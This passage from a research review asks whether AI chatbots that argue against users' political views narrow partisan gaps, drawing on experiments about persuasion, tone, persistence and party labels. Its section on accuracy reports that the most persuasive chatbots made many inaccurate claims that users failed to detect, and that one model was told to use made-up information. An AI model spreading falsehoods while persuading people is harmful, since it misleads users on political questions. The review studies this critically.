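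Walter's results fit this explanation too. People in the text group read all ten arguments, whereas the typical chatbot conversation included only four, and the text did at least as well as the conversation. Across the three studies, conversation clearly beat text only where it probably supplied more information.

The evidence that facts matter is fairly strong. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned their models one of eight persuasion strategies. Providing as many facts and as much evidence as possible worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be persuasive. Reframing the issue around the user's moral values and asking about the user's views at length before arguing both did worse than the simple instruction. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with 0.3 points more persuasion. However, the researchers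 randomised the strategies and not the number of claims, so other differences between the strategies may explain some of this association.

A later experiment came closer to changing the amount of information while keeping the conversation otherwise the same. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) restricted some chatbots to the message length and typing speed of champion debaters. Replies shrank from 294 words to 55, and users waited about a minute and a half for each one. The number of turns hardly changed, but the average number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Persuasion dropped by 4.2 points, and the restricted chatbot did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI.

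If conversation itself were the main reason for AI's persuasiveness, the restricted chatbot should have kept most of its advantage over them. But the restriction changed more than the facts. Users also enjoyed the slower conversations less and felt less understood, although their ratings fell most for argument strength and how much they had learned.

Research on conspiracy theories gives similar, though less direct, support. *Just the facts*, an experiment with 1,297 people, varied GPT-4's debunking conversations in eight ways, and most versions still reduced belief in the conspiracy theories. The researchers attribute the reduction to the facts GPT-4 presented.

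A better test for political chatbots would have one group argue with the chatbot and another read a text making the same claims. If both groups changed their views equally, a good leaflet could replace the chatbot. If the group that argued with the chatbot changed more, it would probably be because the chatbot replied to users' own objections.

Information cannot account for all the differences between the studies. Argyle and colleagues chose two divisive American issues, while the British experiments covered hundreds of topics, many of which participants had probably thought about less. Disagreement with the chatbot does not explain the small American effects, because in the British experiments people who initially disagreed moved by 15.2 points on average, compared with 9.4 points for all participants. This is encouraging for counterarguing chatbots, which only argue with people who disagree,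 although people who already agreed had less room to move.

### The cost in accuracy

The most persuasive chatbots were less accurate. A model with web search checked 466,769 claims from the 2025 British experiments and rated 81% accurate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when instructed to pack in facts, but only 62% were accurate. With other instructions it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. In the combinations of model, training and prompt that persuaded people most, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate.

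Chatbots do not seem to persuade people through falsehoods. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The errors look more like a by-product of making many claims quickly. A chatbot that draws on a long list of checked facts might therefore be just as persuasive without misleading anyone. Walter's lists were a step towards this, but nobody has yet compared a chatbot that uses only checked facts with one that supplies its own.

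Users are unlikely to catch the errors. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people thought the persuader had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). People also felt they had learned a lot from false claims, just as they did from accurate ones. This is a particular risk for a chatbot meant to reduce polarisation, because it could bring the two sides closer by giving each false information.

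### How long the effect lasts

In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after a month. In the 2026 experiments, the last survey took place a median of ten months after the conversation. By then, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

Walter's one-month follow-up came too early to reveal a decline on that scale. If the effects on opinions about Ukraine or immigration fade at a similar rate, a single conversation would leave only a small reduction in polarisation by the following year. Repeated conversations might maintain the reduction, but these experiments tested only how long the effects of short-term exposure last.

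## Checking whether Democrats and Republicans both move

A chatbot that argues against users' politics could make people more moderate on average while persuading only one party, or while hardening the other party's views. These experiments can't fully show why the parties differ, because Democrats and Republicans hear opposite arguments. If Democrats move less, they may be more stubborn, or they may have heard a weaker case. Researchers can separate these explanations by having a chatbot argue the same side to supporters of both parties.

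### Arguing for a candidate

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment run before the 2024 presidential election. In it, 2,306 Americans placed themselves on a scale from 0 (prefer Kamala Harris) to 100 (prefer Donald Trump) and were then randomly assigned to a chatbot that promoted Harris or one that promoted Trump. The conversations lasted about eight minutes and focused on the policy issue or personal quality that each participant cared about most.

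Likely Trump voters who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot shifted 3.9 points towards her. The pro-Trump chatbot also moved likely Harris voters towards him, but apparently by less. According to the published regression, the two chatbots left typical Trump supporters 3.7 points apart, depending on which one they talked to, and typical Harris supporters 2.1 points apart. ("Typical" here means one standard deviation above or below the average starting preference.)

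The effects were much larger in national elections in Canada and Poland in 2025. The opposing chatbots left Canadians about 10 points apart in their preference between Mark Carney and Pierre Poilievre, and Poles about 10 points apart between Rafał Trzaskowski and Karol Nawrocki. In the peer review file for the manuscript *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, the researchers suggest that Americans had already heard so much about Trump that further facts made less difference.

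In all three countries, people who initially opposed the chatbot's candidate moved towards that candidate on average. The researchers report that these opponents moved further than the candidate's existing supporters, and argue that this contradicts theories of motivated reasoning. The opponents' movement is good evidence against widespread backlash, but the comparison with supporters is less reliable. Trump's strongest supporters had little room to increase their support, and regression to the mean would tend to bring their answers down. That drift looks like persuasion by the pro-Harris chatbot and hides persuasion by the pro-Trump one. Comparing Trump supporters who talked to different chatbots avoids this problem.

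One group did move away from the argument it heard. Nawrocki's supporters moved 3.3 points towards his opponent after talking to a pro-Nawrocki chatbot that the researchers had told not to use facts or evidence. They may have found the case for their own candidate unconvincing, or their answers may have drifted down from the top of the scale. Neither would be a backlash against a chatbot arguing for the other side.

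The same researchers came closer to testing a chatbot that argues against users' views in an experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics. Strong opponents heard the case for legalisation and ended up 14.8 points more favourable than opponents in a control group. Strong supporters heard the case against it and ended up 5.6 points less favourable than supporters in a control group. The gap between the two camps therefore narrowed by about 20 points. However, the experiment included only 99 strong opponents, and psychedelics are less closely tied to party than guns or immigration.

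### Feelings, accuracy and lasting effects

In the United States, which chatbot people talked to made no detectable difference to how warmly they felt towards Democrats or Republicans. In Canada, people felt 2 to 4 points warmer towards a party after talking to the chatbot that promoted its leader than after talking to the rival chatbot. In Poland, the difference in warmth towards each candidate's voters was about 5 points. A chatbot that makes the other side's case can improve feelings towards that side, but the American result gives little reason to expect this between Democrats and Republicans.

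Democrats and Republicans may also get arguments that differ in accuracy. The pro-Trump chatbot made more inaccurate claims than the pro-Harris one, and the researchers found the same imbalance when they compared initial responses from 12 models. A counterarguing chatbot built on these models would probably give Democrats more false information than Republicans. The researchers found no link between accuracy and persuasiveness, so measuring only opinion change would not reveal the problem.

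More than a month after the American experiment, Lin and colleagues surveyed participants again, and 84% responded. People whose preference had changed during the conversation kept about a third of that change. This estimate compares each person's early and later changes, so it doesn't rest on random assignment. When the groups that talked to the two chatbots were compared directly, the remaining effect was 26% of the original, too small to distinguish from zero.

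Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, and the effects might not carry over to real political settings (Nature Asia, 2025). Knowing this could also have made participants more guarded.

### Arguing about unfamiliar policies

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) assigned 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5, without warning them that the chatbot might take a side. Participants used it to learn about two obscure topics, one usually supported by liberals and one by conservatives. The conservative topics included covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than a standard marriage.

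Democrats and Republicans responded almost identically to opposing arguments, as parallel persuasion predicts. On conservative topics, the liberal chatbot reduced support among both Democrats and Republicans, with coefficients of −0.85 and −0.79 compared with the neutral chatbot. On liberal topics, the conservative chatbot moved both parties in the conservative direction, with coefficients of 1.44 and 1.42. These coefficients reflect how likely people were to move up or down the scale, not how many points they moved.

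The conservative chatbot did not significantly increase Republicans' support for conservative topics. The researchers suggest a ceiling effect, since Republicans already agreed so strongly that they had little room to move. That is plausible, but the estimate of 0.19 is also imprecise. Its margin of error is about 0.7 either way, so the true effect could be nearly as large as the 0.98 found among Democrats. A ceiling would matter little for a chatbot that argues against users' politics, because it pushes them in the direction where they have the most room to move.

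On liberal topics, the neutral chatbot moved both parties towards the liberal position, and the liberal chatbot had no additional effect. Some of the conservative chatbot's apparent influence may therefore come from comparing it with a neutral chatbot that moved people the other way.

In a second task, participants acted as a city's mayor and divided money between education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. After talking to the conservative chatbot, Democrats cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. After talking to the liberal chatbot, Republicans raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6. If Democrats' initial share for education was at least 10.7 points higher than Republicans', these changes would have brought the parties 10.7 points closer.

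Neither Democrats nor Republicans moved significantly away from the chatbot's side in either task. But the topics were obscure and the mayor's budget was imaginary, so participants had few settled opinions to defend. The experiment is therefore a weak test of backlash on an issue such as gun control.

### Arguing about familiar policies

In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested more familiar issues: gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. Their 1,523 American participants said whether they supported or opposed a proposal on each issue, usually after a three-minute conversation with a chatbot. The researchers instructed some chatbots to argue the liberal or conservative side. They chose others for their liberal or conservative answers in earlier tests and instructed these only to stay on topic and behave naturally.

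Chatbots instructed to argue a side moved people towards it, whether it was liberal or conservative. Their effect was 10.6 percentage points larger than the effect of chatbots that behaved naturally, which was not detectable. Hewitt and colleagues similarly found that default chatbots left the partisan gap almost unchanged.

Chatbots repeating users' own views back to them cannot explain the persuasion, because participants did not tell the chatbot their position before the conversation and the researchers had already decided which side it would argue. If the chatbots had only repeated what users thought, the groups randomly assigned to liberal and conservative chatbots would have ended up with similar opinions.

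Across all the political conversations, people moved 6.1 percentage points less when the chatbot argued against their own party. The researchers had predicted no difference, and their pilot study had suggested the opposite. After they corrected for testing several possible influences, the difference was significant only when they combined the results from the instructed and natural chatbots. They want other researchers to replicate it before anyone treats it as established.

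Based on the published odds ratios, supporters of the opposing party still seem to have moved towards the instructed chatbots' side on average, but much less than other participants did. Participants gave their opinion only once on each proposal, so the experiment can't show which individuals changed their minds.

This result seems to conflict with the findings of Lin and colleagues and, in Britain, Hackenburg and colleagues, who both saw more movement among opponents. The form of the question may explain part of the difference. A firm opponent who moves 4 points on a 100-point scale is still a firm opponent, and would give the same answer as before if the only choices were "support" and "oppose". But a Democrat with doubts about a gun law may need only a small push from a liberal chatbot to switch from "oppose" to "support". A yes-or-no question could therefore make people seem more responsive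 to their own party's arguments, even if everyone's opinion moved equally.

### A claim of backlash

Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, report backlash. In their experiment, 336 Americans discussed defence spending with a chatbot that argued for an increase, argued for a cut or stayed neutral. The researchers conclude that over half of liberals reinforced their original positions when the chatbot argued for an increase, as did a third of conservatives when it argued for a cut.

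Their own table does not support this for liberals. It shows how participants' preferred level of spending changed:

| Group and chatbot | Moved towards higher spending | No change | Moved towards lower spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals, argued for an increase | 37% | 52% | 11% |
| Liberals, neutral | 13% | 74% | 13% |
| Conservatives, argued for a cut | 34% | 43% | 23% |
| Conservatives, neutral | 26% | 57% | 17% |

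Only 11% of liberals moved towards lower spending after hearing the argument for an increase. The "over half" figure seems to be the 52% who gave the same answer as before, which is not backlash. After a neutral conversation, liberals were slightly more likely to move towards lower spending, and much less likely to move towards higher spending, than after the argument for an increase.

The conservatives' result looks more like backlash, but it rests on a difference of three people. Twelve of 35 conservatives (34%) moved away from the argument for a cut, while nine of 35 (26%) moved the same way after talking to the neutral chatbot. The description of those 12 is also inconsistent, because the text reports that eight of them chose a lower spending preference.

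The researchers recruited 514 participants but excluded 178 who had connection errors, sent too few messages or did not finish the survey. If some of them quit because the chatbot annoyed them, the results could understate backlash. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out backlash, but it provides little evidence of it.

### What the shifts imply for the partisan gap

The effect on the partisan gap depends on who talks to which chatbot. Let $s$ be how far an argument moves people whose side it supports, and $o$ how far it moves people on the other side towards it. If both parties respond in the same way, a gap of $G$ becomes

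$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{everyone uses the same one-sided chatbot:}\quad & G + s - o\\
\text{each party uses its own chatbot:}\quad & G + 2s\\
\text{each person meets the opposing side:}\quad & G - 2o
\end{aligned}
$$

The next table applies this to the gun-law example, where the gap starts at 5. The shifts are invented.

| How people respond | Same one-sided chatbot | Own party's chatbot | Opposing side's chatbot |
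|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides move equally ($s = 0.5$, $o = 0.5$) | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Opponents move more ($s = 0.25$, $o = 0.75$) | 4.5 | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| Opponents move less ($s = 0.75$, $o = 0.25$) | 5.5 | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| Opponents move away ($s = 0.5$, $o = -0.25$) | 5.75 | 6 | 5.5 |

A chatbot that argues against each user's politics narrows the gap between Democrats and Republicans if users move towards its argument at all, whether they move more or less than people who already agree with it. The disagreement between Aldahoul and colleagues and Lin and colleagues therefore matters more for a chatbot that argues one side to everybody. That chatbot would narrow the gap if opponents moved more than supporters and widen it if they moved less.

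The table below uses the regressions from the election experiments to estimate roughly how far apart typical supporters of the two candidates would be, on the 100-point scale, after a conversation. "Typical" has the same meaning as before, and the figures for Canada and Poland are for the chatbots that were free to use facts.

| | United States | Canada | Poland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses the left-leaning candidate's chatbot | 81.9 | 65.1 | 63.3 |
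| Everyone uses the right-leaning candidate's chatbot | 83.4 | 67.3 | 67.6 |
| Each side uses its own candidate's chatbot | 85.5 | 76.3 | 75.4 |
| Each side uses the opposing candidate's chatbot | 79.8 | 56.2 | 55.5 |

If everyone used the same chatbot, the choice of candidate would shift average support but make little difference to the gap. The gap depends more on whether people hear their own side or the other. In Canada and Poland, it is about 20 points smaller when people hear the opposing side than when they hear their own, a reduction of roughly a quarter. In the United States, it is less than 6 points smaller, or about 7%.

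These comparisons do not show how much a counterarguing chatbot would reduce the initial gap, because the election experiments had no control group that talked about something else. Some of the 6-point American difference could come from own-side chatbots widening the gap. If people respond equally to both sides, opposing chatbots account for only half of it, or about 3 points. If between a quarter and a third of the 6-point difference lasted, as the follow-up suggests, 1.5 to 2 points would remain after a month.

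People also said they were more likely to vote after talking to a chatbot that supported their own candidate. The pro-Trump chatbot raised this stated likelihood by 2.6 points out of 100 among Trump's supporters, and the pro-Harris chatbot raised it by 2.4 points among Harris's. Neither had a significant effect on it among the other candidate's supporters. If each party used its own chatbot, committed partisans might therefore move further apart and become more likely to vote.

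## Choosing the tone of the disagreement

A chatbot can argue the opposing side's case politely or bluntly, and a few lines in the system prompt are enough to switch between the two. In experiments so far, tone has had little effect on people's final positions but a clear effect on how they feel about those who disagree with them.

### The same argument in two tones

Suppose a user supports making every gun buyer wait a week. A blunt chatbot might reply, "You are wrong. Criminals don't buy from shops, so a wait won't stop them. It just leaves a woman unprotected for seven days while her ex-partner is threatening her."

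Another chatbot might say, "I can see why you want a pause, since some people buy a gun in the worst week of their lives. But a pause may do little about criminals who don't buy from shops, and it might leave a woman unprotected for seven days while her ex-partner is threatening her. How would you weigh her situation?"

Both replies raise the same two objections. The second uses conversationally receptive wording, which signals openness to the other view. It acknowledges the user's reason, hedges with "may" and "might", and never tells her she is wrong. For *Conversational receptiveness* (2020), Yeomans, Minson and colleagues trained an algorithm to recognise such wording. Wikipedia editors who wrote more receptive posts received fewer personal attacks from editors who disagreed with them. People who followed the researchers' "receptiveness recipe" also wrote messages that others saw as more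 persuasive, although a message can seem persuasive without changing anyone's mind.

The question at the end of the second reply is an example of active listening. In *Listening to Understand* (2024), Itzchakov, Weinstein and colleagues divide good listening into attention, comprehension and a positive intention towards the speaker. A person can show these by nodding and keeping eye contact, but a chatbot has to rely on paraphrases and questions. The researchers propose that people who feel heard become less defensive, examine their own view and notice its limits. In their four experiments on disagreements between people, speakers who were listened to better ended up with less extreme attitudes.

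Unlike those listeners, who were not trying to persuade anyone, a counterarguing chatbot has to listen and argue at the same time, and the two can conflict. The polite reply above, unlike the blunt one, concedes a good reason for the waiting period. If a model already tends to echo its user, an instruction to acknowledge the user's view could lead it to agree.

### What tone did to positions

Hruschka and Appel tested both tones in early 2025. Their first experiment had 508 participants, all Democrats or Republicans, and their second had 527 people who roughly matched the American population in age, gender and race. Each participant wrote at least three sentences defending their most extreme position on Ukraine, the budget deficit, gun regulation or energy. GPT-4o-mini received those sentences as the opening message and argued against them, except in the control group, where participants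 chatted about firefighters.

The blunt chatbot had instructions to avoid receptive phrases and use unreceptive ones. The listening chatbot used receptive wording and ended every message with active listening, mainly questions. The first experiment also included a chatbot with receptive wording alone, but the researchers left it out of the second because its effects had not differed from the listening chatbot's.

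They report results as Cohen's *d*, which expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations. If $\bar{c}_1$ and $\bar{c}_2$ are the average changes in two groups, and $s$ is the standard deviation of individual changes within the groups, then

$$d = \frac{\bar{c}_1 - \bar{c}_2}{s}$$

Changes in distance from the midpoint had a standard deviation of about 1.15 points, so a *d* of 0.28 is about 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 5. If the changes follow a bell curve, there is a 58% chance that a randomly chosen person who argued with the chatbot moderated more than a randomly chosen person who talked about firefighters, compared with 50% if the chatbot had no effect.

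The table combines both experiments. Positive numbers mean more moderate positions or kinder views of people who disagree. The two figures marked "about" come from subtracting the other figures in the same row, because the researchers did not report them.

| | Listening chatbot against firefighters | Blunt chatbot against firefighters | Listening chatbot against blunt chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position on the issue | 0.27 | 0.28 | no clear difference |
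| Warmth towards people who disagree | 0.23 | about −0.3 | 0.55 |
| Ratings of their character | 0.31 | about 0 | 0.31 |

The two chatbots moderated participants' positions about equally, even though participants noticed the difference in tone. In the second experiment, they rated the listening chatbot 3.5 standard deviations higher than the blunt one on how well it had listened.

The case for any effect on positions depends heavily on the second experiment. The first experiment on its own showed no significant difference in positions between the four groups (p = 0.236). This doesn't contradict the combined result, because with about 127 people per group, the experiment would have missed an effect as large as the combined estimate roughly two times in five. The comparison between tones is imprecise. One tone could plausibly be better than the other by up to 0.2 standard deviations, about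 70% of the whole effect of arguing.

Other experiments also suggest that listening adds little to persuasion. In *Listen for a change?* (Santoro, Broockman and colleagues, 2025), trained canvassers held ten-minute video conversations about unauthorised immigration with 1,485 people in the United States. The researchers randomly assigned whether canvassers told a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant and, separately, whether they listened well and without judgement. The story reduced prejudice and changed policy attitudes, and these effects lasted. Good listening improved people's opinion of the canvasser and made them think harder, but the story worked just as well without it. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of two chatbots, because the design separates the listening from the argument.

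*Just the facts* tested something similar with conspiracy theories and found that presenting the conversation as a debate did not detectably weaken its effect. Belief fell by 11.9 points out of 100 in the debate version and 10.9 in the standard one, although the experiment could reliably detect only differences of 6 points or more. When GPT-4 had to persuade without evidence or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points, even though its messages contained more stories and appeals to empathy. People may treat a policy they value differently from a factual claim about a plot, but Hackenburg and colleagues found much the same on British political issues. Models that asked about people's views at length before arguing were less persuasive.

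None of this shows that extreme rudeness is harmless. Hruschka and Appel's blunt chatbot was firm and direct, but in the GPT-3 experiment described in *Confronting Core Issues*, attitudes polarised when the arguments were vitriolic.

### What tone did to feelings

The blunt chatbot changed minds as much as the listening one did, but it left people with colder feelings towards their opponents. According to estimates based on the published regression for Hruschka and Appel's second experiment, participants warmed towards people who disagreed with them by about 5 degrees on the feeling thermometer after talking to the listening chatbot, and by 1.5 after talking about firefighters. They cooled by about 1 degree after talking to the blunt chatbot.

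Roughly half of the 0.55 difference between the tones therefore comes from the blunt chatbot doing harm, and the rest from the listening one doing good. Ordinary models are usually polite, and the researchers had to tell the blunt one to avoid receptive phrases, so telling an ordinary chatbot to listen might gain much less than 0.55. The experiments didn't include a counterarguing chatbot with ordinary manners, so they don't show whether this is so.

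The two measures of feeling also gave different results. Compared with the firefighter chat, the blunt chatbot did not worsen ratings of character, such as how selfish or open-minded an opponent would be. The whole difference between the blunt and listening groups came from improvement in the listening group. People can apparently feel colder towards their opponents without thinking worse of their character.

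Receptive wording alone was not enough to warm people's feelings. In the first experiment, the chatbot that used it without active listening did much better than the blunt one on the thermometer (*d* = 0.55) but no better than the firefighter chat (*d* = −0.01). The receptive and listening chatbots did not differ clearly from each other, and Hruschka and Appel say their design can't separate the two techniques. The results therefore don't establish that active listening warms feelings while receptive wording only prevents damage.

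The listening chatbot also made people more willing to talk to the same AI again (*d* = 1.35, compared with the blunt one) and to a human who disagreed with them (*d* = 0.29). The first effect is very large and could matter more than anything that happens in one conversation, because a chatbot can't moderate someone who has stopped using it. The second is a stated intention, and the researchers did not check whether anyone acted on it.

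Participants also wrote more receptively when the chatbot did, by 0.61 standard deviations compared with the blunt group. Yeomans, Minson and colleagues study the same effect between people in *Conversational receptiveness transmits between parties and bridges ideological conflict*. But when Hruschka and Appel then asked their participants to reply to another person's opinion on a different topic, those who had used the listening chatbot wrote no more receptively than the others.

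### Playing devil's advocate with an AI

So far the user has defended their own view while the chatbot attacked it. Teachers who use classroom debates often do the reverse and assign students to argue against what they believe. This forces people to think of the other side's reasons themselves, and research on persuasion suggests that arguments people produce can change their attitudes more, and for longer, than arguments they hear.

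Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) compared the two arrangements in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*. They asked 469 American Democrats and Republicans to imagine a party where an outspoken acquaintance, played by GPT-5.1, gives an opinion on an issue such as postal voting or oil drilling. Participants had to argue the opposite. Some therefore defended their own view, while others had to argue against it because the acquaintance already held it.

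The researchers also varied the tone. In a debate, the chatbot opened with phrases such as "No offense, but..." and kept trying to win. In a discussion, it asked what it was missing and looked for common ground. Some participants could also earn £1 by changing the chatbot's mind or showing it a blind spot. Another 58 people instead wrote an essay for or against their own view. Two weeks later, participants could return to do the same kind of task on a new issue.

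Arguing for their own side reduced people's polarisation more than playing devil's advocate did, at least at first. They moved further towards the opposing position (*d* = 0.20), and the gap between their ratings of people who agreed and disagreed with them shrank more (*d* = 0.21). The researchers had predicted the opposite.

The most likely reason is that the two groups heard different arguments. People who defended their own view heard counterarguments from a fluent chatbot. Devil's advocates had to think of the counterarguments themselves, while an equally fluent chatbot argued for the view they already held. In addition, 17.3% of the devil's advocates failed to argue against the chatbot as assigned.

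Debate and discussion did not differ significantly in their effect on people who defended their own view. The gap between their ratings of the two sides shrank by 0.34 standard deviations after a debate and 0.27 after a discussion. Among devil's advocates, who argued against their own view, discussion narrowed the gap by 0.26 standard deviations more than debate did. But the two modes also differed in content. A chatbot arguing to win praises the devil's advocate's real opinion throughout, while one looking for common ground has to concede some points to the other side. Devil's advocates may have benefited from those concessions rather than from the friendlier tone.

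An adversarial debater can still be receptive, which may help explain why this result differs from the harm that Hruschka and Appel's blunt chatbot did to feelings. In both of Zhu and colleagues' modes, the chatbot finished by commenting on the merits of the participant's arguments, an acknowledgement that the blunt chatbot was told to withhold. Participants had also agreed to a role-playing game, in which opponents are supposed to try to win.

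### Null results and a small comparison group

Several of Zhu and colleagues' predictions failed:

- Across all the AI conversations together, feelings towards opponents did not improve more than they did after writing an essay.
- The bonus did not improve devil's advocates' feelings about the other side.
- People's opinions on three issues that they had not discussed stayed the same.
- The chatbot did not make people more tolerant or more supportive of democratic norms than the essay did.

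People who defended their own view against the chatbot did worse on democratic norms than those who defended it in an essay (*d* = 0.35). But 44% of answers before the task were already at the top of that scale, so it could show a decline much more easily than an improvement.

The comparisons with essays are weak because the few essay writers were split between two tasks. Among people who defended their own view, the chatbot had a clear advantage in shifting opinions (*d* = 0.43, p = 0.017) and a less certain one in improving feelings (*d* = 0.33, p = 0.058). Among devil's advocates, the estimated advantage for feelings was only 0.08, but the margin of error, inferred from the p-value, was nearly 0.4 either way. The chatbot might therefore have helped devil's advocates as much as the others. People also write essays alone, so even a clear advantage over essays would not show that the opponent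 in a chat has to be an AI.

The researchers tested many outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests, and regard their exploratory findings as ideas for later studies. One such finding is that playing devil's advocate may have a delayed benefit. Between the two sessions, people who had done so became slightly more inclined to see things from other people's point of view, perhaps because they forgot the chatbot's arguments sooner than the ones they had worked out themselves. But a third of participants did not return for the second session, and the comparison with essay writers is based on ten people.

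### Why positions and feelings respond to different things

New reasons can change a person's view on waiting periods for guns whatever tone the chatbot takes, because answering a question about the policy means weighing reasons. Tone matters more when the person is asked how they feel about opponents of waiting periods, because they have to picture such an opponent, and a chatbot they have just argued with for ten minutes gives them a recent example. That example is more favourable if the chatbot listened and asked good questions than if it said "you are wrong".

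This would explain why the blunt chatbot could win arguments and still make people colder. It also fits Santoro and colleagues' finding that listening improved people's view of the canvasser, while the story changed their view of the policy. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, defending one's own view had an advantage in improving feelings, and changes of opinion could account for only 15% of it. If people warmed to their opponents mainly because they had come to agree with them, that share should be much larger.

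*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) describes a similar division. People talked to a chatbot before discussing an issue with each other. An opposing chatbot shifted their opinions most, while an agreeable one may have encouraged them to use more affirming language.

Friendliness alone can't explain the improved feelings, because the firefighter chat was pleasant too. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. In one experiment, Democrats spent ten minutes asking a chatbot that played a typical Republican what Republicans think about environmental policy. Others had an equally polite conversation about cats and dogs, or played Space Invaders. Afterwards, the first group rated Republicans at 29 degrees on the thermometer, while both other groups rated them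 at 17.

In another of their experiments, people who found the chatbot informative warmed most to the other side. How empathetic it seemed was a weaker predictor, though the difference was not statistically reliable. So feelings also respond to information, but it has to be about the people on the other side. Users can't learn what opponents of waiting periods are like from facts about waiting periods, but they seem to infer it from the chatbot's manners, even though the chatbot is not one of those opponents.

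Listening can still moderate positions a little. In Hruschka and Appel's experiments, the listening chatbot increased intellectual humility, a person's recognition that their own view might be wrong, and people with more of it moderated slightly more. But the effect of listening on positions through humility was only about 0.04 points in the second experiment, compared with roughly 0.3 for the whole effect of arguing. Such a small effect is easier to see when nobody offers any arguments, which may be why Itzchakov and colleagues found that listening moderates attitudes while the chatbot experiments did not.

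### Whether the warmth lasts

Hruschka and Appel measured everything straight after the conversation, so they can't say whether either effect lasted the day. The other experiments suggest that improved feelings fade quickly. Lira Luttges and colleagues repeated their comparison with a new group of Democrats and found an immediate gain in warmth of 0.46 standard deviations. A week later it was 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero.

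When Zhu and colleagues' participants returned after two weeks, those who had defended their own view no longer showed the improvement in feelings from the first session. But the researchers asked this time about people who disagreed on a different issue, so the improvement may have lasted for the original opponents without extending to new ones. That would still be a serious limitation for a chatbot meant to reduce hostility between parties, because Democrats and Republicans disagree about many issues.

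## Choosing whether the chatbot shows a party identity

A developer can have a chatbot introduce itself as a Democrat, a Republican or neither while keeping its arguments the same. This separates the argument from the party, which rarely happens in ordinary conversation because a person's position on gun laws, for example, already hints at how they vote.

Party labels have temporarily changed how people feel about the parties. No experiment has clearly shown that a label changes how persuasive a chatbot's argument is, but the experiments so far could have missed a modest effect.

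### Separating the party from the opinion

Kim and colleagues ran the most direct test in September 2025, with 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans. Participants picked the issue that mattered most to their vote, such as the economy, abortion or gun policy, and wrote a few sentences about it. GPT-4.1 condensed these into one sentence beginning "I believe", which participants could correct. Participants then rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they agreed with the sentence, and how strongly they thought Democrats and Republicans would agree.

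A chatbot based on the same model then spoke from the viewpoint of the participant's own party or the other party, and either agreed or disagreed with the participant. A Democrat who wanted a one-week wait for gun buyers might read "From the viewpoint of many Republicans, I agree with you". The other versions replaced "Republicans" with "Democrats", "agree" with "disagree", or both. The conversation lasted up to four short exchanges.

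The researchers expected polarisation to fall most when the chatbot took a position unusual for its party, which they call expectation violation. A Republican who opposes gun laws fits what people already believe about Republicans. One who supports a waiting period doesn't, so people have to think about that person, and perhaps about whether party and opinion match as closely as they had assumed.

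The table shows how three of the groups differed afterwards from the group whose own-party chatbot agreed with them. Differences are in points on 0-to-100 scales, and an asterisk marks those that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

| | Own party, disagrees | Other party, agrees | Other party, disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affective polarisation | −3.12* | −5.29* | −3.02* |
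| Warmth towards own party | −2.28* | −1.03* | −0.74 |
| Warmth towards other party | 0.86 | 4.27* | 2.28* |
| Perceived polarisation | −4.62* | −9.64* | −0.93 |
| Perceived distance from own party | 5.36* | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Perceived distance from other party | −2.18* | −11.30* | −1.36 |
| Extremity of own position | −1.37 | 1.05 | −0.71 |

The two surprising chatbots reduced affective polarisation in different ways. People mainly felt colder towards their own side after an own-party chatbot disagreed with them, and mainly felt warmer towards the other side after an other-party chatbot agreed with them. The other-party chatbot also reduced polarisation more, by 11% of the initial difference compared with 7%. It is the better choice for anyone who wants people to like their opponents more rather than their allies less, but it doesn't give the user a counterargument.

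The chatbot's party label determined whether disagreement lowered or raised affective polarisation relative to agreement. When the chatbot was labelled as belonging to the user's own party, disagreement left polarisation 3.1 points lower than agreement did. With the other party's label, disagreement left it 2.3 points higher than agreement did (−3.02 compared with −5.29).

People might simply like a party more when one of its supporters agrees with them and less when one disagrees, which would produce much the same pattern without any surprise. The researchers had asked participants beforehand where they thought each party stood, so they had the data to check whether an opponent who agreed with them had more effect on people who expected disagreement, but their published subgroup analyses split people only by topic and by party.

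Developers have reason to be cautious because the effect differed by party. Disagreement from a chatbot of the user's own party reduced affective polarisation by 5.1 points among Democrats but only 1.0 among Republicans, a statistically significant difference. The researchers suggest that Republicans may be more attached to their party or more sceptical of an AI that contradicts their expectations, but they did not test either explanation.

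### The opponent who disagrees

Affective polarisation was 3.0 points lower in the group whose other-party chatbot disagreed with them than in the comparison group, almost the same reduction as after own-party disagreement. Users would expect a chatbot from the other party to disagree, so its disagreement should have changed little.

Kim and colleagues distrust this figure. They repeated the analysis with only the participants who correctly reported whether the chatbot had mostly agreed or disagreed with them. The reduction shrank to 1.8 points and was no longer significant, while the reductions for the two surprising chatbots remained. The researchers suspect that people had warmed to the chatbot because it was respectful, as its instructions required.

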